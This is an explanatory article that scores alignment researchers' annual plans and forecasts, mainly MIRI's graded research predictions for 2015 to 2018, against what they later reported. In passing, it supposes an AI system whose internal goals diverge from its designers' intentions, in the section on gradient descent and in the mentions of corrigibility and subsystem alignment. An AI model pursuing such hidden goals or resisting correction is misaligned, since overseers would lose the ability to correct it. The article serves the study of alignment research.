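# Yearly Plans by Alignment Researchers Compared with What They Later Reported

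## What annual plan updates are and how they are scored here

An annual plan update is a public post, roughly yearly, in which a researcher or organization reviews past work and states plans or expectations for what comes next. A handful of people and small groups in AI alignment have published these updates for years. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though each author defines it a little differently.

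The three fullest records come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013, published its first plan of this kind in 2011. Wentworth began a series called *The Plan* in 2021. Byrnes, who works on how to align an AGI that learns the way the human brain does, writes a yearly review with plans for the following year.

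MIRI and Wentworth have both worked on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner embedded in its world should form beliefs, make decisions and trust its successors. One typical question is what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove or refute. This work seldom yields a product or a benchmark score, so outsiders depend heavily on the researchers' own accounts of their progress.

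### Readers and origins

Donors are one audience for these plans. MIRI published its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) as part of an effort to be more transparent, and invited supporters to comment. In April 2014 it replaced a chart of its yearly donations at a donor's request. The plans are also aimed at possible recruits, and *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013) closed with a request that readers send promising mathematicians to MIRI. Colleagues read the posts too, and some authors want them to challenge the plans. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) thanked his funder and asked anyone who thought he should spend 2026 differently to make the case.

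Comparing plans with results requires both a forward plan and an annual review, which MIRI at first published separately. In April 2013 it planned to spend the year hosting several mathematics workshops, each probably with four to eight participants and costing about $5,000, writing up open problems, and taking in visiting fellows. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, began the review that December with *2013 in Review* (2013), where he announced separate posts on operations, outreach, two branches of research and fundraising, and a new strategic plan to finish the series. MIRI published that plan, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), the following June and promised in it to do less outreach and more technical research. Byrnes puts his review and plan in a single post, which makes it easier to see what he has carried over.

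In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser (2012) reported what had become of each of the twenty goals in MIRI's 2011 plan. Regular reviews followed for 2013 and 2014, and Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, cited both as models for his review of 2015. Outside alignment, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) reviewed its own 2013 in much the same way, added to a public log of its shortcomings, and said that its goals for 2014 would be more concrete.

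The practice was rarer among individual researchers. A reader of Wentworth's *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) said that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they believed in had been "sorely lacking".

### What the posts contain

The expectations in these posts come in six kinds, which differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them later.

- Graded forecasts of progress. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, predicted progress of 3 out of 5 ("modest") in decision theory for that year.
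- Multi-year programmes. In the same post MIRI announced exploratory research that it would keep out of public view at least through late 2017, with a decision in the autumn on how much more effort to give it.
- Staff and budget targets. MIRI planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017.
- Estimates of the years a plan needs. Wentworth disclosed in 2022 that he had privately given his plan about eight years when he first published it.
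- Task lists for the coming year. Byrnes intends to work out in 2026 what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts.
- Dates for AGI. Wentworth (2021), in *The Plan*, put his median at 10 to 15 years away.

A budget range gives an amount for a specific year, so audited accounts can show whether it was right. A grade of "modest" depends on what the grader means by the word. A predicted AGI date can remain untested for decades, so each year a reader can compare only how far the author has moved it.

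### Five verdicts

Each expectation that has a later report gets one of five verdicts. Most of the examples below come from Muehlhauser's check of the 2011 plan, which has examples of nearly all five.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The author reports the stated result by the stated time | Secure lines of credit for the institute: Muehlhauser reported that it had them |
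| Partly met | The author reports a substantial part of the result | Improve transparency and efficiency: six of nine sub-goals achieved |
| Missed | The time has passed with little to show, and the author never called the goal off | Have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions by mid-2022: Wentworth wrote that this "basically didn't happen" |
| Dropped | The author gave the goal up on purpose and explained why | Expand the board to five independent members: Muehlhauser had decided that a smaller board runs more efficiently |
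| Cannot be scored | The goal has no date, or no outcome would clearly count as failure | Solve open problems in the theory of safe AI: a long-term aim with no date |

A goal counts as dropped if its author deliberately abandoned it, whether or not the reason was good. The reason appears next to the verdict so that readers can judge it for themselves, since reasons are often mixed. Byrnes, for example, planned a third post in a 2025 series, on a world with several competing superintelligences. He gave it up partly because he was still confused after taking many notes, and partly because he had come to expect a single dominant system, which would make the question moot. The confusion alone would look like a failed attempt, but the change of mind looks like a sensible reason to stop. Wentworth's algorithms are a different case because he never abandoned that goal. He spent his time on other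 things, including conferences and training new researchers, and in the 2022 post he still listed getting the theory to work in practice as his next major step.

When an author lists the parts of a goal separately, it is better to score them separately. Of the three transparency sub-goals that MIRI had not achieved by July 2012, Muehlhauser had dropped one (a larger board), was preparing for another (an outside audit of the accounts), and described the third (a policy on keeping records) as in the works. "Partly met" is a fair score for the goal as a whole, but it hides that one part had been dropped.

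A goal reported as "on track" does not count as met. In July 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that a series of posts on open problems in the field by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, was on track, and told readers to expect it from late August. In late September a reader asked whether anyone was still working on it. The following April MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky was drafting an explanation of one such problem and might write up others.

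### Signed error and slip rate

Two of the six kinds of expectation come with numbers that allow something finer than a verdict.

Graded forecasts are scored by signed error, which is reported progress minus predicted progress. If the prediction is 3 and the reported grade is 5, the error is +2, meaning more progress than predicted. If the reported grade is 1, the error is −2. These two errors average to zero even though both forecasts were well off. The average signed error therefore measures whether a forecaster is biased towards optimism or pessimism, while measuring accuracy requires the size of each error, ignoring its sign. Subtraction also treats the steps of a scale as equal. MIRI warned against reading its own grades that way, since three results graded "limited" do not add up to one graded "modest".

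For estimates of remaining time, the measure is the slip rate, which is the number of years the expected finish moved later divided by the number of years between the two estimates.

slip rate = (new finish date − old finish date) ÷ (date of new estimate − date of old estimate)

Suppose a hypothetical researcher says in 2021 that a plan needs 10 more years, and in 2024 that it needs 9 more years. The expected finish has moved from 2031 to 2033, a delay of two years over a three-year period, so the slip rate is 2/3. A rate of 0 means the plan is on schedule, and a negative rate means it is ahead of schedule. A rate of 1 means the estimated time remaining hasn't changed, and a rate above 1 means it has grown.

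The invented researcher's "9 more years" is less encouraging than it sounds, because the slip rate shows that three calendar years removed only one year of remaining work. At that pace, the last nine years of work would take 27, and the plan would finish in 2051 rather than 2033. Two data points are too few to make 2051 a forecast, but the calculation shows how much a slip that looks small can matter when it repeats.

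A good score can be misleading. An author who subtracts a year from the estimate every year will score a perfect 0 whatever has happened in the research, so a 0 is informative only if the author reviewed the work and made a new estimate. The estimate can also fall because the author has narrowed the plan, in which case the old and new estimates cover different work.

Plans can be expected to slip somewhat, because people commonly underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that earlier ones ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 university students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

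### Why the scores are rough

Nearly every verdict comes from the person or organization that made the forecast. MIRI was interested in measurement, but in the 2013 review Muehlhauser wrote that the organization had not yet found numbers that did a decent job of tracking what it cared about. He attributed the lack of progress to the executive time spent on improving operations and to his own failure to set deadlines for the work on metrics. The numerical grades that MIRI published later are also insiders' judgements, though they look more precise.

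Insiders can also assess progress on the same plan differently. In July 2012 Muehlhauser thought the institute was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be by now", and the following April MIRI wrote that the short-term goals of the same 2011 plan were "largely accomplished". Both may be true, since nine months had passed and the later claim covered only short-term goals. But MIRI did not include a list of goals with that claim, so readers cannot tell which ones had progressed in the meantime.

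Authors have a reason to grade themselves generously, because their readers include donors. Muehlhauser's 2012 check ended with an appeal for donations, in a year when one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge and supporters were impatient for more research. Even so, he listed several goals on which little had happened, and Bourgon reported less progress than expected in one of MIRI's research areas for 2015. Such admissions deserve more trust than reported successes because they run against the author's interest. Private research is the hardest to score, because outsiders have nothing to check the author's grade against.

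Wording causes at least as much trouble. Byrnes's main aim for 2026 is to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, prove that no solution exists, or make progress towards either. Almost any year of honest work would satisfy that. MIRI wrote in 2013 that it might or might not hire new mathematical researchers, which no outcome could contradict. Authors can also remember their own wording differently later. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that he "expect/hope[d]" to have his algorithms ready for demonstration in the first half of 2022, but a year later he recalled only the hope. Scoring therefore has to rely on the original text, not the author's later summary of it.

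Some posts were not meant as promises. The 2011 plan gave no dates. Muehlhauser, working from memory, said he had hoped to finish most of it by the end of 2012 but knew the list was longer than the institute could manage. In 2015 MIRI made its plans conditional on how much money it raised, so only the plan for the amount it raised can be scored. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) wrote that he does not try to make his plan happen. He treats it as one of several possible paths and works on problems that many paths share. If such a plan does not come true, that is evidence about his foresight, but much weaker evidence about how well he spent the year.

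A count of hits and misses alone is therefore a bad way to rank people. An author who promises only to make progress cannot miss, and would look more reliable than Wentworth, who named a deliverable and the half-year it was due.

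## Graded forecasts of research progress: MIRI, 2015 to 2018

For each year from 2015 to 2018, MIRI scored every area of its public research twice, once for the progress it expected and once for the progress it thought it had made. The twenty pairs of scores are too few for statistics but enough to see which results MIRI expected and which surprised it.

### The scale and the research areas

MIRI set out its scale for grading research progress in April 2017. A 1 means "limited" progress, a 2 "weak-to-modest", a 3 "modest", a 4 "modest-to-strong" and a 5 "sizable". MIRI had used only the words in earlier posts and later converted them into numbers.

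A year's grade depends on the largest technical result in the area, so ten modest results in decision theory earn a 3, the same as one would. Grades can change abruptly because a single discovery can raise an area from 1 to 4. A year of steady small results can still earn a 1.

Soares's forecasts combined how likely MIRI was to find something important with how large the find would be. For naturalized induction in 2017, he thought small progress was most likely and a large insight improbable, and he forecast a 2. Such a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out three points too low if the large insight occurs.

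The forecasts for 2015 to 2017 covered five areas:

- Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction: how to give probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has no time to settle, and how a reasoner that is part of the world should learn about it.
- Decision theory: how an agent should choose between actions, which includes working out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.
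- Vingean reflection: how a system can have good grounds for trusting a successor that is smarter than itself.
- Error tolerance: how to build a system that stays safe when its designers have made mistakes. Most of MIRI's work here concerned corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.
- Value specification: how to get a system to learn what people want.

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, divided the research differently. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models". Most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification went into "robust delegation", the problem of building a highly capable agent that people can trust with a task. Decision theory stayed as it was. Garrabrant added "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping a system's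 internal parts from working towards goals of their own, and an "other" category for the rest.

### Who made the forecasts, and when

Soares made the forecasts up to 2017, and Garrabrant made those for 2018. MIRI credits both with the grades for 2015 to 2017, and Garrabrant graded 2018 alone. The same two insiders therefore made the forecasts and graded them, and Garrabrant was often grading an area in which he had done much of the work.

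The forecasts differ considerably as evidence of foresight. Nobody outside MIRI saw the 2015 expectations until 2016. MIRI (2016) published Soares's account of them in a strategy update that August, and he explained that he had jotted down a summary earlier in the year of how 2015 had compared with what he expected. Bourgon had used the same summary in his July review. The 2015 "forecasts" are thus Soares's recollections, written down after he knew the results.

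Soares made his 2016 forecasts in the first part of 2016, but they too became public only in the August update. By then MIRI already had what he called a sizable new result in logical uncertainty, which it had not finished writing up. He promised to publish forecasts early from 2017 on, and he did. He recorded his 2017 forecasts on 21 March, and MIRI posted them in April. Garrabrant's forecasts covered February to December 2018, and MIRI posted them in March.

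### The twenty pairs

Each cell below gives the forecast, then the grade that MIRI reported, then the signed error.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 (+2) | 5 → 5 (0) | 2 → 2 (0) |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 (0) | 3 → 3 (0) | 3 → 3 (0) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 (0) | 1 → 4 (+3) | 1 → 4 (+3) |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 (−2) | 3 → 1 (−2) | 1 → 2 (+1) |
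| Value specification | 1 → 1 (0) | 3 → 2 (−1) | 1 → 1 (0) |

For 2018, MIRI (2019) listed the work it had published in each of the new categories next to the grade.

| Category in 2018 | Forecast and grade | Some of the work MIRI listed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 → 2 (−1) | A prisoner's dilemma in which each player pays a cost to model the other |
| Embedded world-models | 3 → 1 (−2) | A Bayesian form of logical induction, not yet written up |
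| Robust delegation | 2 → 1 (−1) | A result on how agents that are uncertain about logic can trust their successors |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 → 2 (0) | A forthcoming paper on the risks from learned optimization |
| Other | 2 → 2 (0) | "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the whole agenda |

MIRI's review of 2017 (MIRI, 2018) gives the 2016 forecast for embedded world-models as 3, but the August 2016 update gives it as "sizable" (a 5), as do MIRI's posts of March 2017, April 2017 and March 2018. The 3 is most likely a copying error from the line above, where the 2015 forecast is also 3, so the table uses 5.

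Ten of the twenty forecasts match the reported grade, four grades were higher than forecast, and six were lower. The signed errors sum to zero, so MIRI was neither optimistic nor pessimistic on balance over the four years. But the errors sum to +4 in 2017 and −4 in 2018, when no grade beat its forecast. The absolute errors total 18 steps, or 0.9 per forecast.

These averages come from subtracting grades, which treats the steps of the scale as equal, so they only describe the twenty pairs. Anyone who thinks the step up to "sizable" is much bigger than the others would weigh the same errors differently.

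MIRI published its ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016 late, but hindsight does not seem to have made them more accurate. They missed by 1.0 on average, compared with 0.8 for the ten forecasts for 2017 and 2018, which MIRI published early. Some of the exact hits were in decision theory, which was easy to forecast because its rating did not change. Soares forecast "modest" three times, and MIRI reported "modest" three times.

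MIRI's forecasts look worse when the pairs are sorted by forecast. MIRI forecast a 3 ten times and a 1 five times, and the grades that followed average 2.4 in both groups. The scale partly explains this, because an area with a forecast of 1 can't be graded lower. Still, a donor who saw "modest" forecast for one area and "limited" for another learned almost nothing about which would do better.

### Against last year's grade

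A forecaster should at least beat the simplest baseline, a carry-forward forecast, which predicts that each area will get the same grade as the year before. This baseline needs a previous grade in the same category, so the direct comparison covers the ten pairs for 2016 and 2017. On those pairs, the carry-forward forecast was off by 0.7 on average and MIRI's forecasts were off by 1.0.

The carry-forward forecast's advantage over MIRI's forecasts comes entirely from 2016, when it missed by 0.4 on average and Soares missed by 1.2. In 2017 Soares did slightly better, with an average miss of 0.8 against 1.0. Only three of the 2018 categories have a grade for the previous year, and in those Garrabrant's errors total four steps, against five for the carry-forward forecast.

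The comparison depends on Vingean reflection. Without it, MIRI's average error for 2016 and 2017 falls to 0.5 and the carry-forward forecast's rises to 0.75. Soares also made the best single forecast of the series. After two years of "sizable" progress in logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, he forecast a 2 for 2017, when the carry-forward forecast would have been 5, and MIRI reported a 2.

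Soares and Garrabrant knew things that the previous year's grades did not reflect, and in most areas that knowledge helped a little. But Soares was badly wrong about one area two years in a row, and those two errors outweighed the gains from the rest of his knowledge.

### Logical induction and the largest surprise

The surprise in Vingean reflection began with a discovery in logical uncertainty.

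Bourgon described two requirements for a reasoner with limited time. First, it should respect the logical relations it knows about. If a computation cannot output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities it assigns to those two outputs should sum to at most 1, even if nobody has run the computation. Second, it should respect patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it should expect an 8 as often as a 3 among the digits it has not computed, even without a proof. By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but the two approaches seemed incompatible.

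In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant (2018) says he thought of the solution in February 2016 while walking to work. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. On day n, the reasoner gives a statement φ the probability P_n(φ), and anyone can buy or sell, at that price, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees each day's prices and bets whenever he likes. Garrabrant's condition is that no such gambler can make unlimited profits.

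Both requirements follow from this condition. Suppose the reasoner prices two mutually exclusive claims at 60 and 70 cents. A gambler who sells one ticket on each collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1, so he gains at least 30 cents, and he can repeat this every day the prices stay there. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is an 8" at 30 cents when about one digit in ten is an 8. A gambler who sells tickets on many digits gains an average of about 20 cents per ticket. To stop gamblers from getting rich without limit, the reasoner has to correct both kinds of mistake.

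It was still unclear whether any reasoner could satisfy the condition. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that continuity would help. Roughly, if a gambler's bets change smoothly as prices change, then somewhere between the prices at which he buys and sells is one at which he does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. Taylor and Garrabrant proved the same day that there is a market no continuous gambler can exploit. Garrabrant says they spent the next six months tidying the theory and never really had to improve the algorithm. For much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public.

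*Logical induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2020), the finished version, restricts the gamblers to strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, which in practice means reasonably fast. A reasoner of this kind, called a logical inductor, also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into the paradoxes of self-reference.

This last property was the one that mattered for Vingean reflection. Because of a version of Gödel's theorem, a system that relies on formal proof cannot in general prove that its own method of proof is reliable, so it cannot fully justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way. A logical inductor does not need such a proof, because it can give its own future beliefs a high probability of being right. In its review of 2016, MIRI (2017) reported that logical induction was surprisingly useful for several "tiling" problems, in which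 an agent has to approve successors that resemble itself. The previous big step in this area had come in late 2012, and MIRI had planned to give the area less attention in 2016 because it assumed that other tools had to come first.

That assumption was reasonable, but it makes the forecast look worse. In the August update, Soares doubted that there were easy gains left in Vingean reflection "absent additional progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory", yet in the same post he forecast sizable progress in logical uncertainty. If he expected that progress, he had less reason to be sure that Vingean reflection would not advance.

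MIRI does not say when Soares wrote his 2016 forecasts. If he wrote them after February, his 5 for logical uncertainty took little foresight, because Garrabrant had already told everyone in the office about his idea. But Soares would then also have known about the idea when he gave Vingean reflection a 1.

Repeating the low forecast in 2017 is harder to excuse. Soares forecast another 1 in March 2017, the same month MIRI reported the 4 for 2016. He based the 2017 forecasts on how many researcher hours would go into each area and how easy he thought progress would be. Yet the April post that contains them also attributes most of the recent progress on Vingean reflection to the new probabilistic methods, which were less than two years old. MIRI later reported significant further progress on the tiling problem in 2017.

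All four grades above 3 in the record belong to logical uncertainty in 2015 and 2016 or to Vingean reflection in 2016 and 2017. These two topics are close to a single line of work, so the value of much of MIRI's best-graded research in these years depends on the value of that work.

### Where progress fell short

Before 2018 the shortfalls were all in error tolerance and value specification.

Corrigibility was a mid-level priority for MIRI in 2015, and Soares had expected modest progress on error tolerance. MIRI fixed some minor defects in its understanding but had no breakthrough. Bourgon suggested that corrigibility might be harder than MIRI had thought, or that it might have to wait for progress elsewhere, because a system that defers to its operators needs a way to represent their uncertainty about what their own preferences imply.

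For 2016 Soares again forecast modest progress, this time based on a plan. Taylor was leading a new agenda on aligning systems that resemble present-day machine learning, which was to take up about half of MIRI's research effort, most of it in error tolerance and value specification. MIRI later reported a 1 and a 2. It blamed the early stage of the work and a lack of time, since researchers had spent a lot of time writing up new results and research proposals. Soares later considered the time spent on writing one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

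This explanation is only partly convincing. Writing took time from every area, yet logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection did very well in the same year. By the August update, Soares also knew that writing had taken up large parts of the first half of the year, and he still said he expected modest progress on the machine-learning agenda.

He cut both forecasts to 1 for 2017, which turned out about right. During that year the researchers on the machine-learning agenda left for other projects, on good terms, and MIRI concluded that the agenda had been less obviously tractable than its other agendas.

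In 2016, the areas MIRI chose to favour made less progress than it had forecast, while the one it chose to neglect made more. MIRI wrote that its 2018 forecasts should give a rough sense of how it planned to allocate its researchers' attention, so forecasts of this kind partly reflect priorities. That would help explain why forecasts of "modest" and "limited" progress were followed by the same average grade, since a decision to work harder on a problem is weak evidence that the work will succeed.

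### Open Philanthropy's review

All the grades so far are MIRI's own. An outside judgement covering 2015 and the first half of 2016 was much less favourable.

Open Philanthropy, which MIRI (2016) described as a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months and received four papers and one result that MIRI had not yet written up. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews, two for each paper except one that was hard to find a reviewer for. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

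Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. It judged the reviewed output comparable to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. Despite strong reservations, it gave MIRI $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

Open Philanthropy used "limited" differently from MIRI. It was judging the agenda as a whole after three years of full-time work, and it had no five-point scale. But three of the papers can be matched to MIRI's grades, and the reviewers' assessments reverse MIRI's order. "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" contain the separate solutions to the two requirements on logical uncertainty. Bourgon called the division into those two problems probably the most important advance of 2015, and MIRI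 gave the area a 5. Reviewers thought neither paper important. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" was MIRI's main result of 2015 in Vingean reflection, which MIRI gave a 3. Its outside reviewer thought it was technically impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could do.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of the criticism. He granted that neither of the logical uncertainty papers was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in how the two related, because the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. He also agreed with nearly all of a review that said the conclusions of "Asymptotic Convergence" "add very little to what is already known". He rejected some points. When another reviewer asked why the paper had not simply used a standard method that weights experts by their past success,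 he replied that the paper includes an example built to show that method failing.

His defence explains a good part of the gap. By the time Bourgon published the 5 for 2015, in July 2016, MIRI had known for months what the two papers would lead to, while most of the reviewers had only the papers. Open Philanthropy also listed logical induction, the result not yet written up, but kept it confidential at MIRI's request while commissioning reviews, and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

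Before the reviews came in, Soares had sent Open Philanthropy another set of forecasts, giving the chances that outside reviewers would call each paper good, "meh" or bad. These forecasts are a useful addition to the five-point grades because someone else decided the outcomes. He gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20 per cent chance of a good verdict, "Asymptotic Convergence" 8 per cent, an unfinished paper on optimal predictors 25 per cent, and the HOL paper 10 per cent. He was right that reviewers would mostly be unimpressed, but he had given the paper they liked best little chance of a good verdict. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in the proofs and wrote that the validity of the results could not be established, but suspected that the proof was fixable. Soares conceded that it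 was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

In a reply to Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a critic argued that weak research or a wrong choice of problem was a much better explanation than the reviewers' supposed lack of context. The critic could hardly imagine a fairer review, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and thought MIRI should have submitted the papers that were best by academic standards.

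MIRI has a partial answer to that last point, because the sample of papers was somewhat unfavourable to it. Soares had listed a further paper, on a long-standing open problem in game theory, and had given it at least a 40 per cent chance of a good verdict, but it was not among the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed. He had also counted the two logical uncertainty papers as one result, while Open Philanthropy counted them as two. The selection leaned towards newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. Even so, a somewhat better sample would not have changed the verdict from "unimpressive" to "sizable".

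A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) reported a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher whom at least one of its close advisers rated as outstanding, and it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the review as a favourable update about its technical output. Despite the size of the grant, Open Philanthropy's advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research on balance, but it now saw a much more solid case that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

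The 5 for logical uncertainty in 2016 therefore has more outside support than any other grade in the table, though that support comes mainly from one enthusiastic expert. The 5 for 2015 has little support apart from what the work led to. Because the grades measure only progress on the chosen problems, they can't resolve Open Philanthropy's other doubt, which was whether the agenda would do much to reduce the risks from advanced AI even if MIRI completed it.

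### How merging the categories hid errors

When Garrabrant merged three areas into robust delegation, MIRI converted the old forecasts and grades to the new category. A grade depends on the largest result, so the converted figure for each year is the highest of the three areas' figures.

In 2016, Vingean reflection had a forecast of 1 and a grade of 4, error tolerance had a forecast of 3 and a grade of 1, and value specification had a forecast of 3 and a grade of 2. Robust delegation, which combines the three, therefore has a forecast of 3 and a grade of 4, the highest of each. Combining them replaces three errors totaling six steps with a single error of one step.

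MIRI pointed this out itself, writing that the 2016 results should count as "multiple prediction failures", that these failures had partly cancelled out because they went in opposite directions, and that its forecasts now looked more accurate than they had been. It printed the old categories underneath so that readers could check.

The same thing happens in 2015, which the warning does not cover. Robust delegation has a forecast of 3 and a grade of 3 for that year, and the two-step miss in error tolerance no longer appears. The average error for 2015 to 2017 is 0.93 in the old categories and 0.67 in the new ones, although nobody had become better at forecasting.

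MIRI's review of 2017, published in November 2018, gives only the merged figures and has no such warning. A reader who started there would see a near miss in 2016, where the older posts record a serious failure. The merged figures for 2017, however, still show the large error in Vingean reflection, with a forecast of 1 and a grade of 4.

Garrabrant also gave his 2018 forecasts in the old categories, with a 2 for Vingean reflection, a 2 for error tolerance and a 1 for value specification. MIRI later graded only robust delegation, so those three forecasts can't be scored.

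### The last forecasts

Garrabrant's forecasts for 2018 were cautious, with none above 3, but three of the five were still too high. The largest miss was in embedded world-models, the successor to the area that had earned two 5s, partly because he graded strictly. Sam Eisenstat had shown that a Bayesian approach could solve a basic problem that had helped motivate logical induction, and Garrabrant thought this result deserved a 2 in this category. Eisenstat found it in 2017 and MIRI wrote it up in 2018, so Garrabrant credited it to 2017 and gave 2018 a 1. MIRI was also frank about the Bayesian form of logical induction, calling the solution "arguably cheating".

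The larger reason is that both the forecasts and the grades excluded research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon, and by 2018 it was keeping new results private by default. More of the year's work stayed private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts. His forecasts may therefore have been wrong because the mathematics went badly, because it went well in private, or because researchers spent their time on private projects and had less time for these areas. MIRI warned that the 2018 grades did not represent its view of its overall progress and were not a good proxy for it.

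In earlier years, a low grade meant that MIRI thought it had found little. From 2018 on, forecasting public progress also required MIRI to predict how much it would decide to publish, and it had just got that prediction wrong. In May 2019, MIRI announced that it would not register new forecasts for that year because it was too difficult to predict what it would disclose.

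## A multi-year research programme: MIRI's 2017 directions and their end

Much of MIRI's private research belonged to a single programme, which it began in 2017 and largely gave up on in December 2020. MIRI described the programme's progress in words and never graded the work on its five-point scale. Five of its posts from those years are enough to compare what it expected with what it later reported.

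### An exploratory start

In April 2017 MIRI gave almost no detail about the new directions, except that they were very preliminary. Its researchers were unsure whether the ideas might also help people build more capable AI, in which case publishing them could bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment research. They also wanted to think without having to weigh the risks of publishing each new result.

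MIRI did not forecast what the work would find. Its only dated commitment was to reassess the programme that autumn, including whether to make some of the projects public. Outsiders could judge the reassessment only by what came after it. At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal to "grow big and grow fast". It explained in May 2019 that the new directions gained much more from a larger team and needed skills that were far easier to hire for. The commitment therefore counts as met, and MIRI evidently decided to expand the programme and keep it private. In its review of the year, MIRI called 2017 "a big transitional year" because the new projects relied much more on programming.

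### The aims MIRI described in 2018

MIRI published a fuller account of the programme's purpose only in November 2018, in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Several MIRI staff wrote the post together under Soares's name. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most present-day AI. In gradient descent, a programmer chooses a measure of error, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce that error. The finished system may perform very well, but nobody has chosen how it does so. Soares wanted a method that would apply just as widely but produce systems that people could understand and direct from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as cheap as existing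 methods, and he did not expect it to recognise cats in pictures any time soon.

Soares compared the danger to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who want other things and now use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a capable system whose internal goals differ from the ones its designers trained it for.

MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that a computer could carry out very transparently, without going back to older AI built from hand-written symbols and rules. It wanted to test some alignment problems that were deeper than any researchers had tested in software before. Its programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language whose programs are built from mathematical functions. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his share of the private research only as various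 kinds of mathematics and implementation.

This choice fit poorly with MIRI's own strategy. In April 2017, MIRI had argued that AGI might come sooner than it used to think and was therefore more likely to resemble present-day machine learning. An alternative to gradient descent is most useful if there is plenty of time to develop it and persuade others to use it. Soares answered that even big improvements in the robustness of current systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. He thought it very possible that MIRI could clear up enough of the basic confusion to pass on its understanding before anyone built AGI.

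### Deconfusion

Soares measured the programme's progress by deconfusion, his term for getting to the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may ask what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were also confused about infinity. A student today can avoid this confusion without being a better mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others later worked out better concepts that teachers can pass on.

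Soares thought that ideas such as "optimization" still had this problem. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, and some alignment difficulties arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But he couldn't say exactly what reasoning about the real world means. Ancient hunter-gatherers who believed that spirits filled the forest were badly wrong about the world, yet they were thinking about it, unlike a Go program. He argued that researchers can't state the alignment problem precisely until they can explain that difference.

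His example of success was logical induction. It excited him because MIRI could now write down a sensible theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody had been able to do a few years earlier. He did not expect machine learning engineers to use it.

Deconfusion is hard to evaluate even when the research is public, because people can think they understand something when they don't. Logical induction gave outsiders a definition and a proof to inspect. Soares conceded that the newer work had produced little of that kind yet, and that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments.

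He had high expectations but mostly gave no dates for them. He wrote that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon", and that some hoped it might eventually open up routes to the whole list of basic alignment problems. He invited software engineers to join because MIRI now believed it could efficiently turn their work into research progress, which it had previously known how to do only with an unusual kind of mathematician.

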